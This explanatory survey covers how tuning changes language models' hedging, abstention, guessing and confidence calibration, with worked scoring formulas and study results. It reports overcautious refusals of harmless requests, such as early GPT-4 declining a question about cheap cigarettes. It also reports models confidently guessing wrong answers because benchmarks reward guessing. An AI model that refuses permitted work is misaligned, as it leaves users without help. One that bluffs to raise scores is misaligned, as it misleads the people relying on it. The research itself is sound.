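Later chat models show no steady trend toward hedging or guessing. Between 2020 and 2023, tuning mostly replaced the GPT models' non-answers with answers, many of them wrong, although gpt-3.5-turbo declined to answer slightly more often than the model before it. OpenAI's later models differ widely. On one test of factual knowledge, o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%. Human feedback can make a model hedge more or guess more, depending on what labelers reward.

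### Why feedback can teach a model to hedge

Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT sometimes gave long, hedging answers to simple questions. They asked it what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. It replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, listed factors such as the density of the cannonball, and only then offered some likely outcomes, from knocking the pumpkin over to obliterating it. The researchers thought the pumpkin would probably just explode. (GPT-3's answer was more definite and much worse. It described pumpkins as strong magnets.)

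OpenAI's researchers suspected that the hedging came partly from their own instructions, which told labelers to reward "epistemic humility", or openness about the limits of one's knowledge. Labelers may therefore have ranked hedged answers above direct ones, and the reward model would have learned the same preference. A labeler reading a hedged answer can't tell whether the model could have given a direct one, so hedging can earn a high reward whether or not the model knows the answer.

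Ouyang and colleagues did not test this explanation. They picked the pumpkin example by hand and did not count how often the model hedged. On TruthfulQA, nearly all of InstructGPT's true answers were informative, so it did not hedge on everything. Some of its caution came from following instructions. When the prompt told models to reply "I have no comment" if they were unsure, the PPO models tended to give true but uninformative answers rather than confident falsehoods. GPT-3 was worse at this.

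*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues, by contrast, that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, so a model trained on their ratings can score higher by inventing something plausible than by admitting ignorance. Both accounts could be right if labelers prefer confidence by default but reward hedging when their instructions emphasise humility. Ouyang and colleagues called for more research on how different instructions to labelers affect the finished model.

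OpenAI described the problem more fully in its 2022 post introducing ChatGPT, which gives three reasons why it was hard to stop the model from writing plausible but wrong answers:

- Reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against.
- Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly.
- Supervised fine-tuning was misleading because the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, and the demonstrations reflected what the human trainers knew.

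The third problem can cause both guessing and hedging. A model gets practice at guessing when a trainer writes down an obscure date that the model never learned, and at hedging when the trainer writes "I don't know" about something the model does know.

Extra caution can lower a model's test score even as it reduces errors. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. When made more cautious, it declines 15 of the 30 questions it would have got wrong. But it can't perfectly separate these from the rest, so it also declines seven it would have got right. Its errors halve, but its score on an ordinary test falls from 70 to 63.

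OpenAI also noticed that ChatGPT could respond that it didn't know an answer, then answer correctly when the question was reworded slightly. GPT-3.5 later did much the same on the faux pas stories. An "I don't know" from a chat model was therefore weak evidence that it couldn't produce the right answer.

### How OpenAI tried to reduce needless refusals in GPT-4

OpenAI traced some of GPT-4's excess caution to instructions that did not make clear which responses labelers should prefer. A model trained on the labelers' comparisons might give advice on committing crimes, but it might also refuse harmless requests or hedge too much.

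To correct this, OpenAI added rule-based reward models to GPT-4's RLHF. These are GPT-4 models that sort responses into categories by following written rules, with no worked examples. Such a model receives the response, a set of rules written by people and sometimes the user's prompt. The rules might ask it to choose among four categories:

- a refusal in the style OpenAI wants
- a refusal in an unwanted style, such as an evasive or rambling one
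- a response with disallowed content
- a safe response that doesn't refuse

The category then raises or lowers the reward. OpenAI can reward GPT-4 for refusing prompts that ask for harmful help and for not refusing prompts known to be safe and answerable. OpenAI can write this distinction down explicitly, whereas in ordinary RLHF it has to be inferred from labelers' choices.

OpenAI illustrates the change with a user who asks where to find cheap cigarettes. An early version of GPT-4 replied that it was programmed not to give information about obtaining illegal or harmful products. The later version warned about smoking but suggested discount tobacco shops and duty-free stores. GPT-4 also followed OpenAI's policies on sensitive requests, such as those for medical advice, 29% more often than GPT-3.5 did.

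These measurements concern safety, so they don't show whether GPT-4 became more willing to commit to an answer on a reasoning problem, where the only risk is a wrong answer. GPT-4 hedged less than gpt-3.5-turbo on the story about Sarah's shoes and others like it, but OpenAI published no experiment linking this to the rule-based rewards.

### Fewer non-answers and more wrong answers

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, measured how often models avoid questions. They used five tasks:

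| Task | What the model has to do | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two numbers of up to 100 digits | 3,142 |
| Anagrams | Rearrange 3 to 20 letters into a word | 1,570 |
| Locality | Name the largest city within a given distance of another | 2,341 |
| Science | Answer multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | 1,544 |
| Transforms | Reformat or edit information, such as a conference schedule | 730 |

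"Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable" (2024) tested ten GPT models. Four were GPT-3 base models of increasing size, from ada to davinci. The others were text-davinci-001, text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003, the March 2023 version of gpt-3.5-turbo and two versions of GPT-4. Every model received each question in 15 wordings, and a program sorted the responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant responses included refusals and hedges, but also text that did not answer the question.

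The tuned models gave more correct answers than the base models, but also more incorrect ones, because they avoided far fewer questions. Avoidance fell steeply from ada to text-davinci-003, rose slightly with gpt-3.5-turbo and almost vanished with GPT-4.

To measure guessing separately from accuracy, Zhou and colleagues looked only at the questions a model did not get right. If a is the share of all responses that were avoidant and i the share that were incorrect, the measure is

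$$\frac{i}{a+i}$$

Suppose one model answers 20 of 100 questions correctly, avoids 60 and gets 20 wrong. It guessed on 20 of the 80 questions it did not get right, or 25%. A second model gets 50 right, avoids 5 and gets 45 wrong, so it guessed on 45 of 50, or 90%. The second model is more than twice as accurate, but it also gives more than twice as many wrong answers.

The models mostly did not avoid more questions as the questions got harder, though a sensible test taker would. Their errors became more common on harder questions, but avoidance rarely rose as quickly. In a separate study, people who checked the models' answers often accepted wrong ones, even on questions they could see were difficult. They reliably caught errors only on easy additions and on a wider range of anagrams, where checking is straightforward.

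The GPT comparison can't isolate the effect of tuning, because it has no results for code-davinci-002, the base model of text-davinci-002. Zhou and colleagues therefore also compared six BLOOM models and three Llama 2 models with tuned versions that had the same pre-training. The tuned models again avoided questions less often and made more errors, though the change was milder in the Llama 2 models. The tuned BLOOM models had supervised fine-tuning on many tasks but no RLHF, so RLHF isn't necessary for this effect. Larger base models also gave more wrong answers than smaller ones, so some of the change came before tuning.

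### Why the chat model could still hedge on short stories

These results seem to conflict with those on theory-of-mind stories, where gpt-3.5-turbo hedged far more than text-davinci-002. Much of the conflict comes from what counts as avoidance. A base model asked to add two numbers may continue with another exercise, and Zhou and colleagues counted this as avoiding the question, although the model expressed no doubt. Tuning removes most of this stray text, so avoidance can fall even if the model writes more often that it isn't sure.

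Zhou and colleagues' closer look at the avoidant responses supports this explanation. In tuned models, these responses shifted from stray text to statements about not knowing the answer. They considered this an improvement, but it was inconsistent and much too small to make up for the overall fall in avoidance.

The theory-of-mind experiment included no base models, so it could not show the fall in stray text. The two studies found similar results for the tuned models they both tested. On Zhou and colleagues' five tasks, avoidance rose slightly from text-davinci-003 to gpt-3.5-turbo and fell again with GPT-4. On the theory-of-mind stories, gpt-3.5-turbo also hedged the most, but there it hedged often enough to finish last.

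The kind of question probably explains that difference. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) distinguish uncertainty caused by an ambiguous question from uncertainty caused by a lack of knowledge. A sum has only one correct answer, so a model can be uncertain only because it can't work out the answer. In a story about a character's beliefs, a model can nearly always find a missing detail that might change the answer, and training that rewards humility makes it more likely to mention that detail.

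Moghaddam and Honey also scored answers differently, marking most inconclusive ones as wrong, whereas Zhou and colleagues would have put them in a separate category. If most of the chat model's roughly 160 errors on the stories were inconclusive, its guessing rate on them was below 50% by Zhou and colleagues' measure. Text-davinci-002's wrong answers were usually confident, so its rate would have been much higher. The chat model can therefore look like the worst reasoner or the most careful one, depending on how inconclusive answers are scored.

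### Why guessing pays on most tests

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they state plausible falsehoods with confidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces these errors to the statistics of pre-training and the way developers score tests.

In pre-training, a model can learn spelling because spelling follows recurring patterns, but birthdays follow none. If a person's birthday is not in the training data, all 365 dates are equally plausible, and a model that imitates ordinary text will often state one. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under simplified conditions, a base model's error rate on such facts should be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every document in the data is accurate.

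Later training could teach the model to reply "I don't know" in these cases, but most tests give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score is p if it answers and zero if it abstains, so answering is better whenever p is above zero. Even a random guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

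Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including BIG-Bench Hard and the hardest problems from MATH, gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, and an honest "I don't know" might still score lower under the grading rules than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

Their remedy is to subtract points for errors. They choose a confidence threshold t and set the penalty for a wrong answer at t/(1 − t), with zero points for abstaining. The expected score for answering is then

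$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, each error costs 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 60% sure of its answer can expect 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. If it were 80% sure, it could expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. With t at 0.5, an error costs 1 point, and the 60% guess becomes worthwhile again, with an expected score of 0.2. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3, the figure in the later version of the paper.)

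On a multiple-choice test with four options, deducting a third of a point for each wrong answer gives blind guessing an expected score of zero (0.25 − 0.75 × 1/3 = 0). Some exams for people, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used such penalties.

Kalai and colleagues' main addition to this old idea is to state the scoring rule in the prompt. If the confidence threshold is hidden, a cautious model will do best under a heavy penalty for wrong answers and a bold one under a light penalty, and neither is better in general. If the prompt states the threshold, the same model can do well at every setting by adjusting how readily it abstains. This works only if the model can tell roughly how likely it is to be right, which is a separate question of calibration.

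The proof describes what an ideal test taker would do but doesn't show how much benchmark scoring has shaped any particular model. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) says that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. Scores affect models indirectly because developers use them partly to choose data, methods and finished models. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards could create a more direct incentive to guess if the checker gives both "I don't know" and a wrong answer zero.

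### Abstention and error rates for GPT-5 and o4-mini

OpenAI's post gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The first three rows of the table are OpenAI's figures for a small GPT-5 model and an older small reasoning model. The other rows are calculated from these.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
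| Correct, of the questions it answered | 46% | 24% |
| Wrong, of the questions it did not get right | 33% | 99% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Points per 100 questions, errors cost 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Points per 100 questions, errors cost 3 | −56 | −201 |

o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than the GPT-5 model, but it also gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of 0.05 points per wrong answer would put the GPT-5 model ahead.

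Both models score below zero with a penalty of 1 or 3, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would beat them. But OpenAI's test did not tell the models about any penalty. The penalties were added afterwards, so these scores can't show whether the models would abstain more if told about them.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) put the scoring rules in the prompt, and GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini. GPT-5-mini had therefore been less accurate on the ordinary test at least partly because it declined questions it could have answered correctly. OpenAI had warned of this behaviour when it launched ChatGPT.

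The researchers also tried a simple way to reduce hallucination on GPT-5 and three models from other companies. Each model answered each SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer. Otherwise it abstained. This reduced errors in all four models but lowered their accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the prompt included the rules, the scores were a reason to adopt it.

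The GPT-5 results don't mean that OpenAI's models had steadily become more cautious, since o4-mini, released well after GPT-4, almost never abstained. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that two earlier reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, left more questions unanswered than GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did, perhaps because they could use their reasoning to notice when they didn't know the answer. In a follow-up to their study, Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of examples of newer models failing in the old ways, including o1-preview and o1-mini attempting problems beyond their ability. A model can abstain more often than its predecessor and still produce many such examples, so the two findings are compatible.

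Models also abstain more readily when the prompt gives them a way to do so. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented names of bacterial species and allowed them to answer "NA" for a species they didn't know. GPT-5 answered "NA" 97.5% of the time, and the much smaller gpt-5-nano 99.5% of the time. Across all models, about a third of the answers described a species that doesn't exist, with rates for individual models ranging from 0.5% to 92%. A model that always answered "NA" would have got a perfect score, so these results show how willing models are to abstain, but not whether they can tell real species from invented ones.

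### A test that penalises guessing

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), by Artificial Analysis, an independent company that compares AI models, introduced a test designed to discourage guessing. Its 6,000 questions, which a language model generated from academic and industry sources, cover six subject areas. When the test launched in November 2025, all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one.

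The main score rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and gives zero for refusals. It runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as correct ones scores 0. Wrong answers therefore carry the equivalent of a penalty of 1 in Kalai and colleagues' scheme, so a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the proportion of wrong answers, as opposed to abstentions, among the questions a model did not get right. This is essentially Zhou and colleagues' measure of guessing. A low rate alone doesn't make a model useful, because a model that knows very little can reach a very low rate by declining almost everything it doesn't know. In one set of results from 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, while GPT-6 Astra had the highest main score, 44.

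In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. This lowered most models' scores although the models had not changed, so comparing scores from before and after the removal to find a trend would be misleading.

The most accurate model does not always guess least. In another set of results, GPT-5.5 was the most accurate, with 57% of its answers correct, but a version of xAI's Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%.

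The results that put GPT-6 Astra first also limit how much it could have guessed. The three most accurate entries were versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the third got 65% of the questions right, so GPT-6 Astra got at most 65% right. Its main score was 44, so it got at most 21% wrong (65 minus 44), which is 60% of the questions it did not get right. If its accuracy was lower, it guessed less. For example, if it got 55% right, it got 11% wrong, which is about 24% of the questions it did not get right.

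## Does tuning damage a model's sense of when it is right?

Tuning usually makes a model's confidence a worse guide to whether it is right. On part of MMLU, the GPT-4 base model's confidence matched its accuracy almost exactly, and post-training made the average mismatch about ten times as large. Some of this damage is easy to repair, and when tuned GPT models stated their confidence as a number, it was often more accurate than their answer probabilities. OpenAI stopped publishing such comparisons after GPT-4, so most newer evidence comes from open models such as Llama and Qwen. In those models, rewarding accurate confidence during training prevents much of the damage.

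### How researchers measure calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. A model can be calibrated without being accurate. For example, a model that is right 30% of the time and always has 30% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

The usual measure is expected calibration error. Researchers sort a model's N answers into M groups, or bins, by confidence, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy:

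$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here |B_m| is the number of answers in bin m, and acc and conf are their accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It has 90% confidence in 80 of them and gets 60 right, which is 75%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15. It has 60% confidence in the other 20 and gets 12 right, so there is no gap. The calibration error is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0, or 0.12.

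The error doesn't show whether a model is too confident or not confident enough, and its value depends on how researchers choose the bins. A model can also have zero error even if its confidence is no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If the model in the example had 72% confidence in all 100 answers, its error would be zero, but its confidence wouldn't help a user decide which answers to check.

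Researchers therefore often also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The model in the example scores 0.56.

The result also depends on where the confidence comes from. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish three sources:

- **Answer probabilities** are the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens of its answer.
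- **Stated confidence** is what the model writes when asked how sure it is, such as "80%".
- **Behaviour** includes hedging, refusing to answer and choosing words such as "probably".

Answer probabilities are harder to interpret after written reasoning than when the answer is a single letter. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) lists chain-of-thought reasoning, along with reinforcement learning, as a threat to calibration. A likely reason is that once a model has written out a calculation, it gives a high probability to the number the calculation leads to, even if the calculation is wrong.

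Most users see only the text, and Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* that different readers attach different probabilities to the same phrase. Their paper represents the confidence in a sentence as a range of readers' interpretations, because a single number would not show this disagreement.

### GPT-4 before and after post-training

OpenAI compared GPT-4's answer probabilities with its accuracy on a subset of MMLU. The calibration error was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after post-training, so the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from less than one percentage point to more than seven. GPT-4's average score on multiple-choice exams hardly changed after RLHF, so a model can keep its accuracy while its confidence becomes less reliable.

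An error of 0.074 may be worse than it looks. The plots cover all four options for each question. If the error was calculated the same way, even a model that was completely certain every time would have an error of only about 0.07 at GPT-4's overall MMLU accuracy of 86.4%. The gap between the probabilities it gave and how often the options were correct would be about 0.14 for the options it chose, but less than 0.05 for the ones it rejected, which make up three-quarters of the total. OpenAI did not give the model's accuracy on the subset, so this estimate is rough.

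The comparison covers post-training as a whole, although the plot labels the second model "ppo". It uses only answer probabilities, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4 became worse at stating its confidence in words.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked for similar results in reports on nine newer models or model families, including GPT-5.5 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS. They found no calibration results in those reports, but acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases elsewhere.

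### Why RLHF can make a model too certain

Pre-training rewards accurate probabilities. Suppose a model can't tell certain questions apart, and option B is right in 70% of them. If it gives B a probability of q, its average score in pre-training is

$$0.7\log q + 0.3\log(1-q)$$

which is highest when q is 0.7. Giving B a higher probability would gain a little when B is right but lose more when it is wrong.

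RLHF has no such balance. If the reward model scores B higher than the alternative, the average reward is highest when the model chooses B every time. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) say RLHF may harm calibration because it moves probability towards the preferred answers instead of matching how often each answer occurs. They also found that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of Llama 2 70B's answer probabilities.

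The penalty for moving away from the SFT model limits this sharpening only weakly. With InstructGPT's setting, a reward difference of just 0.05 would multiply the odds in favour of B by e^2.5, or about 12, if training ran to completion. The model's probability for B would rise from 70% to 97%, although B would still be right only 70% of the time.

### Do reward models prefer confident answers?

Reward models can also directly reward confident wording. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took answers from a standard test of reward models and made two versions of each, one with a high confidence score (7 to 10) and one with a low score (0 to 3). The reward models consistently rated the high-confidence version higher, even when people had rejected the answer.

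The researchers also compared an open Llama 3 model and an open Llama 2 model before and after training on preferences. They asked each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 10 after answering everyday multiple-choice questions. The ratings varied before this training but clustered near 10 afterwards.

However, calibration error did not always rise. In Leng and colleagues' main experiments, ordinary PPO lowered the Llama 3 model's error in nine of 12 comparisons with the SFT version. On GSM8K with written reasoning, for example, the error fell from 0.44 to 0.26 as accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence was about 98% before PPO and almost 100% afterwards. In that case, the error fell because the model solved more problems correctly, not because it became better at judging its answers.

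Leng and colleagues tried two remedies. PPO-M retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score:

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Here r̂ is the score for the answer without its stated confidence, r̄ is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If the model states full confidence, an answer that scores 0.4 above average gains an extra 0.4, and one that scores 0.4 below average loses an extra 0.4.

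On CommonsenseQA without written reasoning, PPO-C reduced the Llama model's calibration error from 0.173 under ordinary PPO to 0.046, with similar accuracy. But the measure of how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones stayed at 0.58, so the method had mostly corrected the general level of confidence. PPO-C also relies on the reward model to judge which answers are good, so it can still encourage confidence in a wrong answer that people like.

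*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined wording instead of numbers, using a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open chatbot project. The reward model gave plain answers an average score of 4.0, answers that expressed certainty 0.8, and answers that expressed doubt −1.9. It therefore penalised doubt most, but the strongest wording didn't score highest. People relied on plain answers 86% of the time and on answers that expressed doubt only 10% of the time, so a plain answer already seemed confident to them.

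These reward models were not OpenAI's. OpenAI told InstructGPT's labelers to reward openness about uncertainty, which could have pushed its reward model in the other direction.

### Can a temperature setting repair calibration?

If training has made all of a model's probabilities too extreme by a similar amount, a single adjustment can correct them. Temperature scaling changes each probability p_i to

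$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

where T is the temperature. With two options and T at 2.5, probabilities of 97% and 3% become 80% and 20%. The most likely answer stays the same, so this doesn't affect accuracy if the model always picks that answer.

Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested the calibration of Anthropic's models. The largest base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the options were listed, and calibration usually improved with model size and with examples in the prompt. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse, because even the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, tended not to choose it.

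After RLHF, the models' answer probabilities looked badly calibrated, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected them on three tests, so RLHF had preserved much of the information about which answers were uncertain. Kadavath and colleagues described this as a quick experiment and warned that heavier reinforcement learning might cause damage that adjusting the temperature couldn't fix.

In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that the shift in calibration after RLHF varies, so they predicted a separate temperature for each token. They report that this improved calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier methods on three tests and kept the performance gains from RLHF.

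Temperature has less effect on how confident a model sounds. *Relying on the Unreliable* found that models still expressed certainty more often than doubt at the highest temperature settings. A developer can therefore correct a model's probabilities without changing how confident its answers sound to users.

### Asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 how sure they are

Tian and colleagues compared answer probabilities with stated confidence in gpt-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They used 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science questions from SciQ, and all of TruthfulQA. OpenAI did not provide token probabilities, so the researchers estimated answer probability by sampling ten answers to each question and taking the share that agreed with the most common one. For stated confidence, they asked the models for one or more guesses with a probability for each, and used the guess with the highest probability.

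These are the calibration errors:

| Model and source of confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo, ten sampled answers | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, stated for one guess | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, stated for four guesses | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4, ten sampled answers | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| GPT-4, stated for one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
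| GPT-4, stated for four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

Stated confidence was better calibrated in every case. Asking the models for four guesses helped a lot on SciQ and TruthfulQA, perhaps because it made them consider alternatives, which also reduces overconfidence in people. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not help.

Temperature scaling helped less here than in Kadavath and colleagues' experiment. On SciQ, it reduced the error of GPT-4's sampled probabilities only from 0.219 to 0.165. The sampling method may be part of the reason, because when all ten answers agree, the estimated probability is 100%, and no temperature can lower it.

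The researchers also had the models choose from phrases such as "almost certain" and "likely". They converted the phrases to probabilities in two ways, first using a survey of 123 people and then using how often the model was right when it chose each phrase on a separate set of questions. For GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, the error was 0.241 with the survey and 0.082 with the model's own accuracy. GPT-4's choice of phrase was informative about its accuracy, but readers who took the phrases in their usual sense would have trusted the answers too much or too little.

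Tian and colleagues found that asking a model how confident it is can work better than estimating its confidence by counting sampled answers. They did not test the GPT base models, so their results do not show that asking recovers all the calibration lost in tuning.

### Open models before and after tuning

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open base models with their tuned versions on MMLU. They tested each tuned model with and without its chat template, the fixed format that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. The table gives the calibration error of the answer probabilities.

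| Model | Base | Tuned, no chat template | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and calibration error by 13.1 points. The chat template added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 2.7 points of calibration error. Tuning therefore caused most of the increase in calibration error, but the increase varied widely between models. It was about 2 points for the larger Llama model and 32 points for the smaller Gemma model.

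The difference remained when the researchers asked each model to state its confidence in each of the four options separately, as a percentage, in words, or by judging whether the option was true. Every tuned model had a higher error than its base version with all three methods. With the chat template, the smaller Gemma model's error for stated percentages was 0.71. Only one option in four is correct, so a model that gave every option about 96% would have the same error.

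This result seems less favourable to stated confidence than Tian and colleagues' result, but the tasks differed. Tian and colleagues asked models to rate their own best guess, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked them to rate options they would not have chosen.

The researchers also showed each tuned model the same answer either as its own reply or as part of the user's message. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher, depending on the method, when the answer appeared as the model's own. Moving the answer into the user's message reduced overconfidence without retraining. For the larger Llama model, though, the difference in stated confidence was only 2 points.

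### Training on verifiable rewards

A checking program gives the same reward to a lucky guess as to a correct answer the model is confident in, so ordinary training on verifiable rewards does not reward a model for reporting its confidence accurately. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) measured the effect on two Qwen models and a Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning from R1. They trained the models on mathematics, then tested them on mathematics and on less familiar reasoning and factual knowledge tasks. They also tried two methods that reward accurate confidence, RLCR and their own RL-ARC.

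Each cell gives the accuracy, then the calibration error of stated confidence:

| Model and tests | Before this training | Verifiable rewards | RLCR | RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 41.2%, 0.54 | 56.9%, 0.40 | 54.8%, 0.22 | 56.5%, 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, other tests | 43.5%, 0.49 | 47.6%, 0.50 | 46.0%, 0.20 | 47.3%, 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 55.6%, 0.42 | 66.6%, 0.32 | 66.0%, 0.16 | 66.1%, 0.15 |
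| Qwen3-8B, other tests | 51.4%, 0.34 | 47.2%, 0.48 | 51.0%, 0.22 | 51.6%, 0.17 |
| Llama-8B, mathematics | 33.2%, 0.63 | 59.5%, 0.35 | 52.1%, 0.29 | 56.7%, 0.25 |
| Llama-8B, other tests | 46.0%, 0.44 | 40.5%, 0.53 | 42.1%, 0.28 | 43.3%, 0.19 |

After training with ordinary verifiable rewards, calibration error fell on mathematics and rose on the other tests. It fell on mathematics mostly because the models became more accurate, as with PPO on GSM8K. Their average stated confidence was probably about 95% or more both before and after training. On the other tests, two of the three models became less accurate and all three became more overconfident.

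The Qwen2.5 model was already badly calibrated before this training, although Lee and Lee describe it as a pre-trained model. Good calibration in base models mostly concerns the probabilities they assign to answers, and it doesn't guarantee that a model can put its confidence into words.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

RLCR has the model state its confidence, c, and subtracts a penalty that depends on how far this is from the result. If z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

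$$R = z - (z-c)^2$$

A correct answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one loses 0.81. If the model's chance of being right is p, its average reward is

$$p - p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)c^2$$

which is highest when c equals p. A model that is right 70% of the time earns an average of 0.49 if it states 70% and 0.40 if it states 100%. At the best setting the average reward is p², so the model also gains by becoming more accurate. It can't do better by deliberately giving wrong answers with zero confidence, which would earn nothing.

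In every comparison in Lee and Lee's experiments, RLCR reduced the error more than ordinary verifiable rewards did. It lowered the Llama model's accuracy on mathematics by 7 points, but Qwen3's by less than 1 point.

RL-ARC adds a separate rating of the reasoning. When the answer is correct, the model loses reward if its confidence in the answer differs from its confidence in the reasoning. When the answer is wrong, it loses more if it was confident in the reasoning. This reduced the error further and recovered some of the lost accuracy. On the other tests, however, the Qwen2.5 model's AUROC was only 0.54 with either method, so its stated confidence still hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, even though it had come closer to the model's average accuracy.

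Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, instead measured confidence from the model's internal activity. Their method, RLCM, adds a probe, a small network that reads this activity partway through a solution and estimates the chance that the model will reach the right answer. To check these estimates, the researchers stop the solution at several points and have the model answer immediately, several times at each point. The model gets extra reward when the probe's confidence is higher at points where these answers are usually correct than at other points.

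They started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's reasoning. These are the overall results on five mathematics tests:

| Measure | Before this training | GRPO with verifiable rewards | RLCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54.3% | 62.1% | 61.8% |
| Calibration error | 0.101 | 0.130 | 0.091 |
| Part of the error due to overconfidence | 0.066 | 0.065 | 0.036 |

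RLCM kept nearly all of the gain in accuracy and lowered the calibration error slightly below its starting level. Ordinary training raised the error. The part due to overconfidence hardly changed overall, though it rose on the difficult AIME tests. On the easier MATH-500, the model got 89% of the problems right after GRPO, and the entire error came from the probe's estimates being too low.

GRPO also lowered the error on programming, logic and science tests, whereas Lee and Lee found that verifiable rewards usually made calibration worse outside mathematics. Both results can be right because the two teams measured confidence differently. A probe trained to predict success may pick up uncertainty that is missing from the model's stated confidence. Wang and colleagues' comparison with RLCR is hard to interpret for the same reason. RLCR had a higher error than ordinary GRPO (0.189 against 0.130),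 but they measured RLCR's confidence from the model's statements and GRPO's with the probe.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) after reinforcement learning may be another remedy. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared SFT, GRPO and a preference-training method on the same data, starting from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had already gone through reinforcement learning. SFT restored good calibration. More GRPO narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy by raising accuracy, but did not make the model much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The training data covered the same seven tasks as the tests and included practice at judging answers, so the improved calibration might not carry over to unfamiliar questions.

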